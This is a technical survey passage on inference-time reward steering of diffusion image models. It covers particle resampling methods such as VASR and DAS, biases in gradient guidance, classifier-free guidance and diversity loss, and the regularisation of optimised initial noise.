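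They also compared the images' average score with the best image's score. Four independent SDXL images had an average ImageReward score of 0.87, and the best of the four averaged 1.24. Steering at λ = 10 raised the average to 1.21 but the best only to 1.30, while diversity fell from 0.248 to 0.071. Most of the gain in the average therefore came from making the other images resemble the best one.

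The similarity among the four images in a run does not matter to a user who keeps only the best one, which is slightly better with steering. But for a user who wants four alternatives to choose from, steering removes most of the variety.

### VASR and the two sources of variance

Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *VASR*, analyse resampling by splitting its random error into two parts. Continuation variance comes from chance in how the copies finish, and residual variance from chance in how many copies each particle gets. Suppose particle i has weight wᵢ and expects mᵢ copies, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its final exp(r). Then the continuation variance is, on average,

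Σ wᵢ² · σᵢ² / mᵢ

Particles with uncertain outcomes should therefore get more copies. Suppose two particles both have a weight of 1, their standard deviations are 3 and 1, and they share four copies. Two copies each give a total variance of 9/2 + 1/2 = 5, while three and one give 9/3 + 1/1 = 4. In general, the best number of copies m is proportional to w · σ, the particle's weight times its standard deviation. Since σ is unknown, Shekhar and colleagues assume it is proportional to exp(r) and set m in proportion to w · exp(r).

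The assumption is reasonable if all the scores are about equally noisy, because a fixed error in r changes exp(r) by a fixed percentage. Shekhar and colleagues found roughly this pattern with Stable Diffusion on one prompt. They ran each of 40 particles to completion ten times, and the variance of each particle's final scores was 0.02 to 0.04 whether its average score was high or low.

VASR controls the residual variance with systematic resampling. If a particle's expected share is half of 1,000 copies, multinomial resampling gives its number of copies a variance of 250. With systematic resampling, this variance never exceeds 1/4.

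The allocation is less new than its derivation makes it look, because it is the difference rule at λ = 1 apart from an optional rescaling of the scores. Each copy inherits the weight w/m, which is proportional to exp(−r), so at the next resampling w · exp(r) is the exponential of the change in score. The main change from Feynman-Kac steering with the difference rule is the systematic draw.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

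Shekhar and colleagues tested VASR on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). The base model generates images of any class, and the score is the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the requested class. At λ = 1, the tilt multiplies p(x) by that probability, which by Bayes' rule gives the distribution of images of the requested class. Real images of that class therefore show roughly what a perfect sampler would produce.

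The benchmark comes from Jain and colleagues, who calculate FID against real images from the dataset. A low FID here means accurate sampling from the tilted distribution, not similarity to the base model's usual output. The values are on a much smaller scale than most published FIDs, so they are only useful for comparing methods within the benchmark.

Besides VASR and Feynman-Kac steering, the comparison has four methods:

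- DPS is gradient guidance without particles.
- The twisted sampler, TDS, also follows the gradient, but runs several particles and adjusts their weights to correct for the push.
- DAS, the method of Kim and colleagues, adds a gradual increase in the strength of the score.
- DTS, the method of Jain and colleagues, builds a tree of partly denoised images and uses the scores of finished images to update the branches they came from.

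The results below are for CIFAR-10, after a million model calls. MMD is a distance between image sets, similar to KID, and diversity is the average cosine distance between CLIP vectors.

| Method | FID | MMD | Average log probability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.256 | 1.297 | −0.273 | 0.531 |
| Feynman-Kac | 0.241 | 0.923 | −0.181 | 0.517 |
| TDS | 0.418 | 2.100 | −0.043 | 0.486 |
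| DAS | 0.205 | 0.738 | −0.537 | 0.532 |
| DTS | 0.180 | 0.744 | −0.301 | 0.540 |
| VASR | 0.132 | 0.598 | −0.205 | 0.541 |

The twisted sampler has the highest score, the lowest diversity and the worst FID. Its average log probability corresponds to a typical probability of 96%, which is suspiciously high. Jain and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was right about 85% of the time. When it was wrong, it gave the true class a probability below one half, so its average log probability on real images can't be above 0.15 · ln 0.5, or −0.10, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 90%. If Shekhar and colleagues used a similar classifier, the twisted sampler's images scored higher than real ones do. The sample pictures of cars in their paper were also nearly identical.

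DPS samples are about as diverse as VASR's, but their FID is almost twice as high, and some of the images look unlike anything the base model would normally make. DPS has no particle weights to correct the errors that the gradient introduces.

In Jain and colleagues' own run of the benchmark, the twisted sampler again had the lowest diversity on CIFAR-10, at 0.469. The scores for DPS are less stable. In that run, DPS had the highest average log probability, −0.002, and an FID of 0.486. Differences in implementation can evidently change its results a great deal.

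The MNIST results cover single digits and a harder task, in which any even digit or any odd digit is acceptable.

| Method | Single: FID | Single: MMD | Single: log prob. | Single: diversity | Even/odd: FID | Even/odd: MMD | Even/odd: log prob. | Even/odd: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 1.008 | 0.360 | −0.167 | 0.487 | 1.471 | 0.449 | −0.186 | 0.491 |
| Feynman-Kac | 0.037 | 0.163 | −0.026 | 0.457 | 0.056 | 0.241 | −0.032 | 0.456 |
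| TDS | 0.101 | 0.485 | −0.013 | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.785 | −0.018 | 0.430 |
| DAS | 0.030 | 0.120 | −0.023 | 0.456 | 0.037 | 0.159 | −0.027 | 0.457 |
| DTS | 0.019 | 0.100 | −0.020 | 0.494 | 0.014 | 0.075 | −0.015 | 0.616 |
| VASR | 0.015 | 0.087 | −0.020 | 0.495 | 0.014 | 0.084 | −0.016 | 0.616 |

The even/odd task shows the effect of lineage loss most clearly. A good sampler should produce all five acceptable digits, but in Jain and colleagues' tests the twisted sampler made too many twos and too few fours, even though both are equally correct. Repeated copying had amplified small differences that came from classifier confidence or chance. VASR and DTS had much higher diversity on this task than the other methods. VASR was also about 66 times faster than DTS on CIFAR-10 because it can run its particles in parallel.

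### Surviving lineages and λ

Shekhar and colleagues compared systematic and multinomial resampling on CIFAR-10, using 2,000 particles and the same allocation for both to isolate the effect of the resampling scheme. Systematic resampling kept about 1.5 times as many lineages, close to the theoretical maximum of 1.6. They counted how many particles had at least one copy at each resampling but didn't trace descent back to the initial noise, so the number of original particles with surviving descendants could be much smaller.

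Shekhar and colleagues also raised λ from 1 to 15 under systematic resampling. The average number of surviving lineages fell from about 1,500 to about 1,000, and FID worsened from about 0.40 to about 1.65. At around λ = 4, the lineage count and FID were similar to those of multinomial resampling. They conclude that VASR's advantage comes mainly from the lineages it preserves.

The λ test is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because raising λ also changes the target. At λ = 15, even a perfect sampler would concentrate on the images the classifier scores highest, and FID against all the real images would get worse. The comparison of resampling schemes at a fixed λ avoids this problem and suggests that better resampling preserves variety. However, the λ test can't show how much of the rise in FID came from lost lineages.

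### Harder selection for text-to-image generation

For Stable Diffusion, Shekhar and colleagues switched to VASR-MAX, a variant that selects more aggressively. Their main formula gives all K places to the best particle, which leaves a single lineage after each resampling, as soft value-based decoding does. But in their pseudocode, only surplus copies go to the best particle and every other survivor keeps one place, so many lineages can remain.

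They give two reasons for abandoning the convergence guarantee. First, the noise in intermediate scores is about as large as the differences between particles in this setting, which makes proportional copying unreliable. Second, the user wants one good image, not a representative sample. The second reason is stronger, because a user who keeps one image doesn't need the other lineages. Always copying the top particle doesn't remove the effect of the noise, since that particle may have scored highest by luck.

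On DrawBench, VASR-MAX got higher ImageReward scores than Feynman-Kac steering at every budget. On 45 animal prompts, Feynman-Kac steering got the highest aesthetic scores, but the example images visibly departed from the prompt or looked wrong. Jain and colleagues saw the same over-optimisation on all of these prompts. VASR-MAX scored slightly lower, but its examples looked more faithful. Shekhar and colleagues didn't report diversity for these experiments, so it is unclear how similar VASR-MAX's images are across seeds.

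### Tempering and DAS

Kim and colleagues address the unreliable early scores directly. Their method, DAS, multiplies the score by a factor that starts at 0 and rises to 1. After s denoising steps, the factor is

(1 + γ)ˢ − 1

until it reaches 1. With their usual setting of γ = 0.008, it is 0.17 after 20 steps and 0.49 after 50, and reaches 1 after about 87 of the 100 steps. Statisticians call this tempering. The final target stays the same, because the score counts in full by the end.

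Tempering keeps the early weights more even. In the example with a 0.3-point lead at λ = 10, multiplying the score by 0.17, as tempering does after 20 steps, raises the effective sample size from 1.3 to 3.8. A blurry early estimate can no longer eliminate most of the population. DAS also pushes each particle along the gradient of the score, so it needs a differentiable scorer. Tempering weakens this push in the early steps, when the gradient is least reliable.

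The theory supports tempering only in part. Kim and colleagues prove that, when the number of particles is large, tempering never increases an upper bound on the sampling error, but reducing that bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

The experiments are more persuasive. When Kim and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward higher LAION aesthetic scores without tempering, held-out ImageReward scores stayed low even with 32 particles. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for high aesthetic and ImageReward scores. In the main tests, DAS with 16 particles reached aesthetic scores and PickScores similar to or higher than those of fine-tuned models. Its held-out scores and diversity were about as good as those of gradient guidance, which raised the target scores much less.

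A further test limited DAS and SEIKO, a fine-tuning method, to 1,024 queries each to the aesthetic scorer. DAS fitted a substitute scorer to the results and used it to steer sampling. Each method had two versions, which estimated the substitute's uncertainty differently.

| Measure | DAS, UCB version | SEIKO, UCB version | DAS, Bootstrap version | SEIKO, Bootstrap version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score (target) | 6.77 | 6.88 | 6.73 | 6.51 |
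| ImageReward (held out) | 1.25 | −0.31 | 1.27 | −1.01 |
| HPSv2 (held out) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Diversity by LPIPS | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Diversity by CLIP entropy | 41.1 | 38.5 | 40.6 | 40.4 |

The two UCB versions reached nearly the same aesthetic score, but DAS did far better on ImageReward and produced more varied images by both measures in the last two rows. The difference can't come from tempering alone, because only SEIKO changes the model's weights.

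The reason DAS keeps so much variety is less certain. Kim and colleagues attribute it to sampling from the reward-tilted distribution instead of maximising the score. But their main aesthetic tests set λ to 100, at which a lead of 0.1 points multiplies an image's likelihood relative to its rival by about 22,000. A target tilted that strongly may itself be narrow, so part of the variety may remain because the sampler, with 16 particles, falls well short of the target.

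The CIFAR-10 benchmark also suggests that DAS steers cautiously. DAS had the lowest average log probability in both sets of results, −0.537 in Shekhar and colleagues' and −0.584 in Jain and colleagues'. Its FID was still better than that of Feynman-Kac steering or the twisted sampler in both. Those two methods reached higher log probabilities, but in doing so they moved their images further from real ones.

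### Later remedies

Several other changes aim to preserve more lineages with the same amount of computation. A funnel-shaped schedule starts with many particles and reduces the number as the images take shape. For example, using twelve particles for the first 50 steps and four for the last 50 takes the same number of model calls as using eight for all 100. The larger early population loses fewer lineages by chance when the scores are least informative.

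The strength of the score can also adapt to the particles. Kim and colleagues tested a version of DAS that raises the tempering factor only as fast as it can while maintaining a target effective sample size. It worked about as well as the fixed schedules, so the choice of schedule seems to matter less than whether there is a schedule at all.

Another option is to choose better starting noise, because resampling can only select among the lineages it starts with. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) applies parallel tempering to this problem. The technique generally runs several random searches with different tilt strengths and lets them swap states. The weakly tilted searches move freely between different kinds of image, and the swaps pass their states to the strongly tilted searches, which could otherwise stay stuck on the first good composition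 they reach.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that most particle methods use the score mainly after the base model has proposed the next states, so they can need many particles and still end up with very uneven weights. Twisting changes the proposals to favour high scores. A trust region limits how much they can change in each round. Without that limit, a large change based on a few poor estimates could itself concentrate the particles in one place.

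Random moves after resampling can separate copies that would otherwise stay close together. The sampler adds some noise to each copy and denoises it again, much as Ma and colleagues do in their search over paths. If the moves leave the intermediate target distribution unchanged, they add variety without introducing a new bias. But small moves mostly change details, and a composition that resampling has eliminated can return only if a move is large enough to change the picture's layout.

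## Gradient guidance and over-concentration

Particle steering can only choose among states that the base model proposes, whereas gradient guidance pushes the state towards a higher score. An exact formula for this push would let a single trajectory sample from the reward-tilted distribution, but it requires averaging over every image that could still emerge from the current state, which takes too much computation for a real model. Practical methods therefore estimate the push from one or a few predicted images, which makes the outputs cluster too tightly even when the scorer is perfect.

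### The exact correction

The average in question is the Doob h-function:

h(xₜ) = E[exp(λ · r(x₀)) | xₜ]

It covers all the finished images x₀ that the base model could produce from the noisy state xₜ. Its logarithm is λ times the soft value used in particle steering. For a deterministic sampler, Dandapanthula and Boffi give the exact push as

t/(1 − t) · ∇ ln h(xₜ)

Here t is the noise level, from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a finished image, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the state. The factor t/(1 − t) comes from a reference process that adds so much fresh noise early on that the finished image doesn't depend on the starting noise. Without that independence, an exact tilt would have to favour some starting noises over others, but the sampler always draws them from the same bell curve. Adding that much noise early is numerically unstable, so real samplers add less. Dandapanthula and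 Boffi calculate that the reduced noise moves the mean too little and leaves too much variance, which partly offsets the errors described below.

The usual shortcut, the plug-in estimate, replaces the average over all possible images with an average over k predicted ones. Each prediction comes from a short inner denoising run or from a network trained to jump most of the way to a finished image. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi et al., 2026) explains why any finite k gives a biased result. The average of k exponentiated scores is unbiased, but the push depends on its logarithm, which is biased because the average is noisy.

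With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so the push follows the plain average score. Suppose half the images reachable from state A score 0 and half score 2, while every image reachable from state B scores 1. At λ = 1, h is 4.19 for A and 2.72 for B, so the exact method favours A, which has an even chance of leading to an image that scores 2. The average score is 1 for both states, so the one-image shortcut treats them as equally good.

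### A bell curve and a single peak

Dandapanthula and Boffi's bell-curve example, mentioned earlier, shows the consequences. The base model's outputs have mean μ and variance σ², and the score is −(x₀ − a)², which peaks at a. Given a noisy state, the finished value also follows a bell curve. Its mean m is the clean-image estimate, and its variance v is the uncertainty that remains. Apart from terms that don't depend on the state, the two methods climb these functions:

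- Exact: −λ(m − a)² / (1 + 2λv)
- One-image shortcut: −λ(m − a)²

The exact push is weaker while the outcome is still uncertain, because some possible outcomes already lie near the peak and dominate the exponentiated average. The shortcut pushes at full strength from the start. In this example, scoring the clean-image estimate gives the same push as the average over random single predictions, so the result also applies to that common practice.

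The outcome depends only on x = λσ². The exact tilt leaves a fraction 1/(1 + 2x) of the variance, and the shortcut leaves exp(−2x). Under the tilt, the mean moves a fraction 2x/(1 + 2x) of the way from μ to a. Under the shortcut, that fraction is √(πx) · exp(−x) · erfi(√x), where erfi is the imaginary error function.

| x | Variance left: exact tilt | Variance left: shortcut | Mean's progress to the peak: exact tilt | Mean's progress to the peak: shortcut |
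|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 61% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 33% | 14% | 67% | 108% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.8% | 80% | 128% |
| 4 | 11% | 0.03% | 89% | 121% |

Samples overshoot 100% even though every push is toward the peak. This happens because the clean-image estimate is an average, so it lies closer to μ than the value the deterministic sampler would reach from the same state. Once guidance has moved the estimate to the peak, the sampler would end beyond the peak without further guidance, and later pushes correct only part of the error.

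Overshoot and contraction add more drift than is needed to reach a given score. When the peak is two standard deviations from the mean, with σ = 1 and λ = 1, the shortcut reaches an average score of −0.16 at a KL divergence of 2.88 nats. An exact tilt needs λ of about 4 to reach that score, but drifts by only 2.24 nats. Lowering λ in the shortcut doesn't solve the problem, because when λ is low enough to leave the correct 33% of the variance, the mean still moves 77% of the way to the peak instead of 67%.

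Dandapanthula and Boffi also analyse flow map reward guidance, which scores the image that the deterministic sampler would reach. The mean of its samples never overshoots, but their variance still shrinks by a factor of exp(−2πλσ), so avoiding the overshoot isn't enough to preserve diversity.

The shortcut's error also depends on the curvature of the score. Takakura and colleagues point out that if the score is linear, the shortcut gives the exact push in the bell-curve example. The error appears when the score levels off at a peak, as it must if the scorer rates one kind of image highest.

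### Why more predictions barely help

With several predictions, the push becomes an average over them, weighted by exp(λ · score). Predictions near the peak get more weight, which weakens the push as the exact formula requires. This works only if some predictions land near the peak.

Random draws from a bell curve seldom fall far from the mean. On average, the largest of k draws is at most √(2 ln k) standard deviations above it. This limit is 2.0 for 8 predictions, 2.9 for 64, and 4.1 for 4,096. If the peak is ten standard deviations away, even 4,096 predictions are unlikely to include one near it.

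Dandapanthula and Boffi turn this into a bound on the final outputs. For a fixed λ, the output with k predictions differs from the one-prediction output by at most a constant times √(ln k). The estimate converges to the exact value as k goes to infinity, but very slowly. On FLUX.1-dev, generating a guided image took 11 to 23 seconds with one prediction and 37 to 76 seconds with eight.

### High-scoring images in a distant mode

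Many prompts have several separate kinds of good image, or modes, with few plausible images in between. The exact correction can steer a trajectory towards a distant mode, because a very high score there raises h even when the chance of reaching it is small. The shortcut relies on a single prediction, which usually lands in the mode that is already most likely from the current state, so it gets almost no signal from the others.

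Dandapanthula and Boffi prove an extreme case. The base distribution consists of two equal bell curves centred at −μ and μ, and the score is 0 for positive values and −R for negative ones. The probabilities of finishing on the better side are:

- 1/(1 + exp(−λR)) under the exact tilt
- 1/2 under plug-in guidance with any finite number of predictions
- 1 − 2^(−n) for the best of n guided runs

The second result depends on the score being flat, with zero gradient everywhere except at the jump. Guidance therefore leaves the trajectories unchanged, and by symmetry half of them finish on each side. Best-of-n works because the runs start from different noise and are compared at the end by score rather than by gradient. In simulations with a similar step score, 50.2% of single runs finished on the better side, compared with 93.1% for the best of four, close to the predicted 93.75%.

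The theorem doesn't rule out guidance changing the mix of modes, since guidance did shift trajectories towards the better mode when a smooth score was centred there. Best-of-n doesn't reproduce the tilt either. If λR = 1, the tilt puts 73% of outputs on the better side, while the best of four puts 94% there.

In a checkerboard test, guidance left samples too spread out because it failed to select modes. The base model sampled from 18 separate squares, and the score was a smooth bump centred on one point. At λ = 10, exact samples from the tilted distribution had a total variance of 0.457. Guidance gave 1.930 with one prediction and 1.397 with eight, because too many samples stayed in low-scoring squares. The same algorithm can therefore produce samples that are too narrow within each mode and too spread out across modes, and the two errors could cancel in a single measure of variety.

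### Reward damping

In the bell-curve example, the exact push and the shortcut differ only by the factor 1 + 2λv. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore divide λ by that factor at every step:

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λv), where v = σ²t² / (t² + (1 − t)²σ²)

At pure noise, v equals σ², and it falls to zero as the image takes shape. With λσ² = 1, the strength starts at λ/3 and rises to λ by the end. This schedule reproduces the exact tilt for a bell curve with equal variance in every direction, and it needs no extra predictions. Like the tempering in DAS, it limits the influence of scores while predictions are still unreliable.

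For images, nobody knows a single correct σ, so the user tunes it. Setting σ to zero switches the damping off. In simulations with unequal modes or stretched bell curves, damping restored much of the lost spread, but with a two-peaked score it only partly corrected the clustering. Damping also doesn't solve the problem of distant modes, so Dandapanthula and Boffi combine it with best-of-n.

### Tests on FLUX.1

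For images, Dandapanthula and Boffi used FLUX.1-dev with three scorers. The first rewarded brightness in part of the picture and led to the image with the missing welder described earlier. The second measured blueness as the average blue value minus the averages for red and green. The third was ImageReward.

With the blueness score, ordinary guidance turned a scene of an artist by candlelight into a flat blue picture without the artist or the candles, and removed the orange from a fox's fur. Damped guidance gave very blue pictures that kept the artist and left the fox orange. With ImageReward, ordinary guidance left out an archaeologist's brush and did not split a scene between above and below ground as requested, while the damped examples included the brush and the split.

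These comparisons use four images per condition and include no measure of diversity or drift. Guidance strength also differed in two of the six tests, where the ordinary run used λ = 50 and the damped run used λ = 100. The version with eight predictions always used λ = 50.

The tests also can't separate the benefit of the schedule from that of a lower λ. Dandapanthula and Boffi guided only five of the 28 denoising steps, starting early but skipping the noisiest. If those five steps all fell in the noisier half of the run, λₜ hardly changed between them. In four of the six tests it would have stayed near 33, so a constant λ of 33 would have done almost the same. In another test, of a market scene, it would have been about 67, stronger than the ordinary run's 50. The sampler also rescaled every gradient to the same length, so the size of each push no longer followed the theory.

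The only FLUX.1 test with numerical results concerns mode selection. A vision-language model scored each picture of a diner on whether it clearly showed a neon sign with the word "ECLIPSE". The table gives the average probability the model assigned to "yes" over 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guidance, one prediction | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
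| Guidance, eight predictions | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the probability it was supposed to raise. This is poor optimisation, although Dandapanthula and Boffi describe it as reward hacking, which would have raised the score. Damping did better than no guidance for single images, but the difference is within the margin of error. When the best of 16 images is selected, all four methods do about equally well, so selection accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

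### Steepest guidance

Takakura and colleagues stop trying to estimate ln h. At each step, they push in the direction that most improves the expected final score for a given amount of drift:

push = λ · g(t)² · ∇ E[r(x₀) | xₜ]

Here g(t) is the amount of fresh noise the sampler adds. No logarithm is involved, so a finite number of predictions gives an unbiased estimate if the predictions are true samples of what the base model would produce. In practice, the predictions are approximate, so some bias remains.

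For a smooth scorer, this is the same average-score gradient that the one-image shortcut follows. Takakura and colleagues removed the bias by changing the goal, so the outputs don't follow the reward-tilted distribution. Their sampler adds fresh noise at every step, which preserves some spread. Solving its equations for the bell-curve example gives a remaining variance of (1 − exp(−4x))/(4x). At x = 1, 25% of the variance remains, compared with 14% for the shortcut and 33% for the tilt. The mean moves 86% of the way to the peak.

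They also estimate the gradient differently. For each predicted image, they find the change in the current state that would make that image more likely, multiply it by the image's score and average the results. This doesn't require a gradient from the scorer, so it works even when the score is file size. It also provides a signal when the score is flat on both sides of a jump, because moving the state changes the chance of finishing on the better side. The two-mode theorem's result of 1/2 therefore applies to methods that differentiate the score, not to every method that uses a finite number of predictions.

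Takakura and colleagues tested this on two bell curves centred at −3 and 3, with a score of 10 for positive values. Steepest guidance produced samples in the right mode, but their distribution had the wrong shape. A sampled estimate of the Doob correction sometimes led to the wrong mode. A regularised version of steepest guidance, which also pulls the outputs towards the base distribution and adds more noise, came close to the exact tilt.

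The image experiment compared average scores over 32 images per method, using a prompt for a portrait of a golden-yellow lion. On FLUX.1-dev, steepest guidance raised ImageReward from 0.05 to 1.66. Soft value-based decoding, which repeatedly copies the best particle, reached 0.92, and the sampled Doob correction reached 0.45. Each method was optimising this score, so the results don't show whether steepest guidance steers better or drifts further from the prior.

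A second test steered images towards blueness and used ImageReward as a proxy for drift. The regularised version scored higher on ImageReward at the same blueness. But ImageReward doesn't measure diversity, so a set of nearly identical lions could still score well.

The method can also optimise a score for the whole set of images, including one that rewards differences between them. Takakura and colleagues used the average score of the worst half of the outputs as a set-level objective. Optimising that average raised it further than optimising the overall average did. Set-level scores bring back some bias because the sampler has to estimate the whole distribution from a limited batch.

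### Classifier-free guidance

Most text-to-image models lose variety before anyone adds a scorer, because they use classifier-free guidance. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt c and once without it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the combination as

ε̂(xₜ) + s · (ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ))

At s = 1, this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. A larger s exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes.

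*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance doesn't sample from the distribution its formula seems to target. That distribution is proportional to p(x) · p(c|x)^s, where p(c|x) is the probability that image x belongs with prompt c. It is a reward tilt of the prompted model's distribution, with ln p(c|x) as the score and λ = s − 1. The cause of the mismatch resembles plug-in bias. An exact method would raise p(c|x₀) to the power s for each possible finished image x₀ and then average the results, but guidance averages first and then raises the average to the power s. If two equally likely finished images have p(c|x₀) values of 0.9 and 0.1 and s = 2, the exact average is 0.41, while guidance uses 0.25.

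Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*, calculate how guidance affects diversity when the data consist of many Gaussian classes. While the noisy classes overlap, guidance pulls the state towards a point beyond the centre of the requested class and narrows the spread around it. If the class centres have a variance of 1 around zero and each noisy class has a variance of 1, then at s = 3 the target point is 1.5 times as far out as the class centre, and the variance around it is 0.5. The effect reverses at s = 0.5, where the target point is 0.67 times as far out and the variance is 1.33.

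Later in the run, the state may lie so clearly within one class that small changes to it don't affect p(c|x). The guidance push then vanishes, and the ordinary prompted model can restore the correct distribution. *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) shows that this recovery becomes complete for two well-separated classes as the number of dimensions grows. In the paper's simulations, strong guidance left the spread at 1.00 in 200 dimensions but reduced it to 0.83 in five.

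Ventura and colleagues find that the recovery fails if the number of classes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They argue that text prompts create an enormous number of classes, since a prompt can combine three to five of roughly a thousand concepts. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because five concepts allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents an image with 16,384 numbers, and exponential growth with that dimension would normally mean far more classes. Their other explanation, that distortion persists wherever classes overlap, is more convincing because the images for similar prompts clearly overlap. They also prove that the variance shrinks in any number of dimensions when classes vary continuously.

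Their measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.5 agree. Across 50 prompts with 20 images each, stronger guidance moved the average image further out and reduced the variance, in both CLIP and DINOv2 features.

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) assume that the prompted model's distribution has several distinct clusters and the unprompted model's has a single broad one. Under these assumptions, guidance exaggerates each cluster's distinctive features, but also concentrates the outputs around the image that would be generated from starting noise of exactly zero.

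They tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts whose images split almost evenly between two kinds, such as a subject facing left or right. An all-zero start can produce artifacts, so they removed only the noise's coarse patterns, which determine the layout. They then generated images from 512 ordinary seeds at each guidance strength. As guidance became stronger, more images matched the kind the altered noise produced. The other kind didn't disappear, which fits their proof that this concentration has a limit.

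Moderate guidance also removes bad images. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* reports that DiT-XL/2's FID on ImageNet fell from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at s = 1.5. At high strengths, errors in the network's predictions become a separate problem. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that with any such error, strong enough guidance pushes samples outside the range of the data. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows this kind of damage in CIFAR-10 images generated from the same seeds. The cars had saturated colours and had lost fine detail at s = 10, and patches of colour hid much of their structure at s = 20.

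Researchers have proposed changes to the formula that keep more variety. Pavasovic and colleagues multiply the difference between the two predictions by a power of its own size, which makes the push weaker when the predictions nearly agree. Ventura and colleagues start with strong guidance and lower s below 1 later in the run, so that the last steps spread the images out again. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, using this weaker setting for 50% to 70% of the steps increased variety, and the images still matched the prompt well. By some of their measures, the images were more varied than those of the prompted model without guidance, which is still prior drift even though it avoids diversity collapse.

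## Optimising the initial noise, for reward and for variety

Noise optimisation generates a finished image, then changes the noise it started from. It therefore doesn't need to predict the finished image, as gradient guidance does when it acts on half-finished ones. The images can still end up far outside the model's usual range. Researchers have also used noise optimisation to make a batch of images more varied.

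### Passing the gradient back to the noise

With the weights and prompt fixed, a deterministic sampler is a function M that turns starting noise z into an image M(z). Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, look for the z that maximises the score r(M(z)). Each round has four steps:

1. Run the whole sampler from z and score the finished image.
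2. Calculate how small changes to the image would change its score.
3. Work back through the denoising steps with the chain rule, which converts this into the effect of small changes to z.
4. Move z slightly in the direction that raises the score.

With a stochastic sampler, the method also adjusts the noise added at each step. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from 16,384 random numbers, so a 50-step run has more than 800,000 numbers to adjust. This finer control makes the score rise faster. The method raised the LAION aesthetic score from 5.37 to 8.59 in about five minutes per image, while best-of-N reached 6.53 in ten.

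Unlike best-of-N, noise optimisation has no limit on how much more likely it can make an image, because it can build a noise vector that the sampler would never draw.

### Typical and untypical noise

Even with fixed weights, the images can leave the base model's range, because that range also depends on the noise the model receives. Ordinary noise consists of independent numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

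First, the norm of the initial noise (the square root of the sum of squares) is nearly constant. For 16,384 numbers it is about 128, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The sampler almost never draws a vector near zero, even though the probability density is highest there, because the region around zero is so small. Second, the noise has no structure, so a number's value does not depend on its position or neighbours.

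The network was trained on noise with both properties, and Tang and colleagues argue that it can make large errors on other noise, which produces images outside its usual range. When they asked for a black duck and optimised for brightness, the duck was white after 50 rounds. In a two-dimensional test, the base model's samples formed a ring with a radius of 0.8 to 1.2, and the score was highest at a point about 2 from the centre. After 1,000 rounds, every sample had left the ring.

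Rescaling the noise to a norm of 128 does not remove patterns from it, because every number is multiplied by the same factor. A checkerboard of +1s and −1s, for example, already has a norm of exactly 128, so rescaling leaves it unchanged.

In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) tested whether a penalty for an unusual norm would remove a checkerboard used as the starting pattern for the one-step version of FLUX. After 10,000 rounds of adjusting the pattern to reduce the penalty, the checkerboard was still clearly visible. Penalties on the mean and variance, or on how often extreme values occur, didn't remove it either.

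### The probability regulariser

Tang and colleagues penalise noise that would be improbable as a random draw. They cut z into m pieces of k numbers each, usually with k = 2, and calculate two quantities. M₁ is the norm of the average piece, which should be near zero. M₂ is the distance between the pieces' covariance matrix and the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Standard inequalities then limit how likely random noise is to deviate this much. For the average, the limit is

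p₁ = 2 · exp(−m · M₁² / (2k)), capped at 1

If optimisation adds 0.1 to each of the 16,384 numbers, the norm rises by about 0.6, which is within its normal variation. But M₁ becomes about 0.14 and p₁ about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so this check detects a change that a norm penalty would miss.

A similar formula gives p₂ for the covariance. The optimisation maximises the score plus a multiple of the average of ln p₁ + ln p₂ over random shuffles of the numbers. Tang and colleagues shuffle because reordering independent numbers doesn't change their distribution.

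Shuffling also prevents the penalty from detecting an unlikely order of noise values, because the penalty averaged over all possible orders can't depend on the original order. If you sorted an ordinary noise vector from smallest to largest, its average penalty would stay the same, although the sampler would never draw such a vector.

The regulariser nevertheless helped in practice. With contradictory goals, such as a bright picture of a black rabbit, it slowed the rise in score slightly but kept the images closer to the prompt. When the target was the LAION aesthetic score, the regulariser stopped the held-out HPSv2 scores and PickScores from falling during optimisation, and the aesthetic score rose about as fast as without it. The effect was smaller than in the brightness tests because the noise became atypical more slowly.

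### Penalties on the spectrum and on the output

Hwang and colleagues add a penalty based on the noise's power spectrum, the strength of each spatial frequency. In random noise, all frequencies have about the same expected strength. The penalty averages the strengths in groups of 16 and compares each average with the expected value. Starting from the checkerboard, it produced noise without a visible pattern and a clean picture. The regulariser from Tang and colleagues left some structure and took about 50 times as long.

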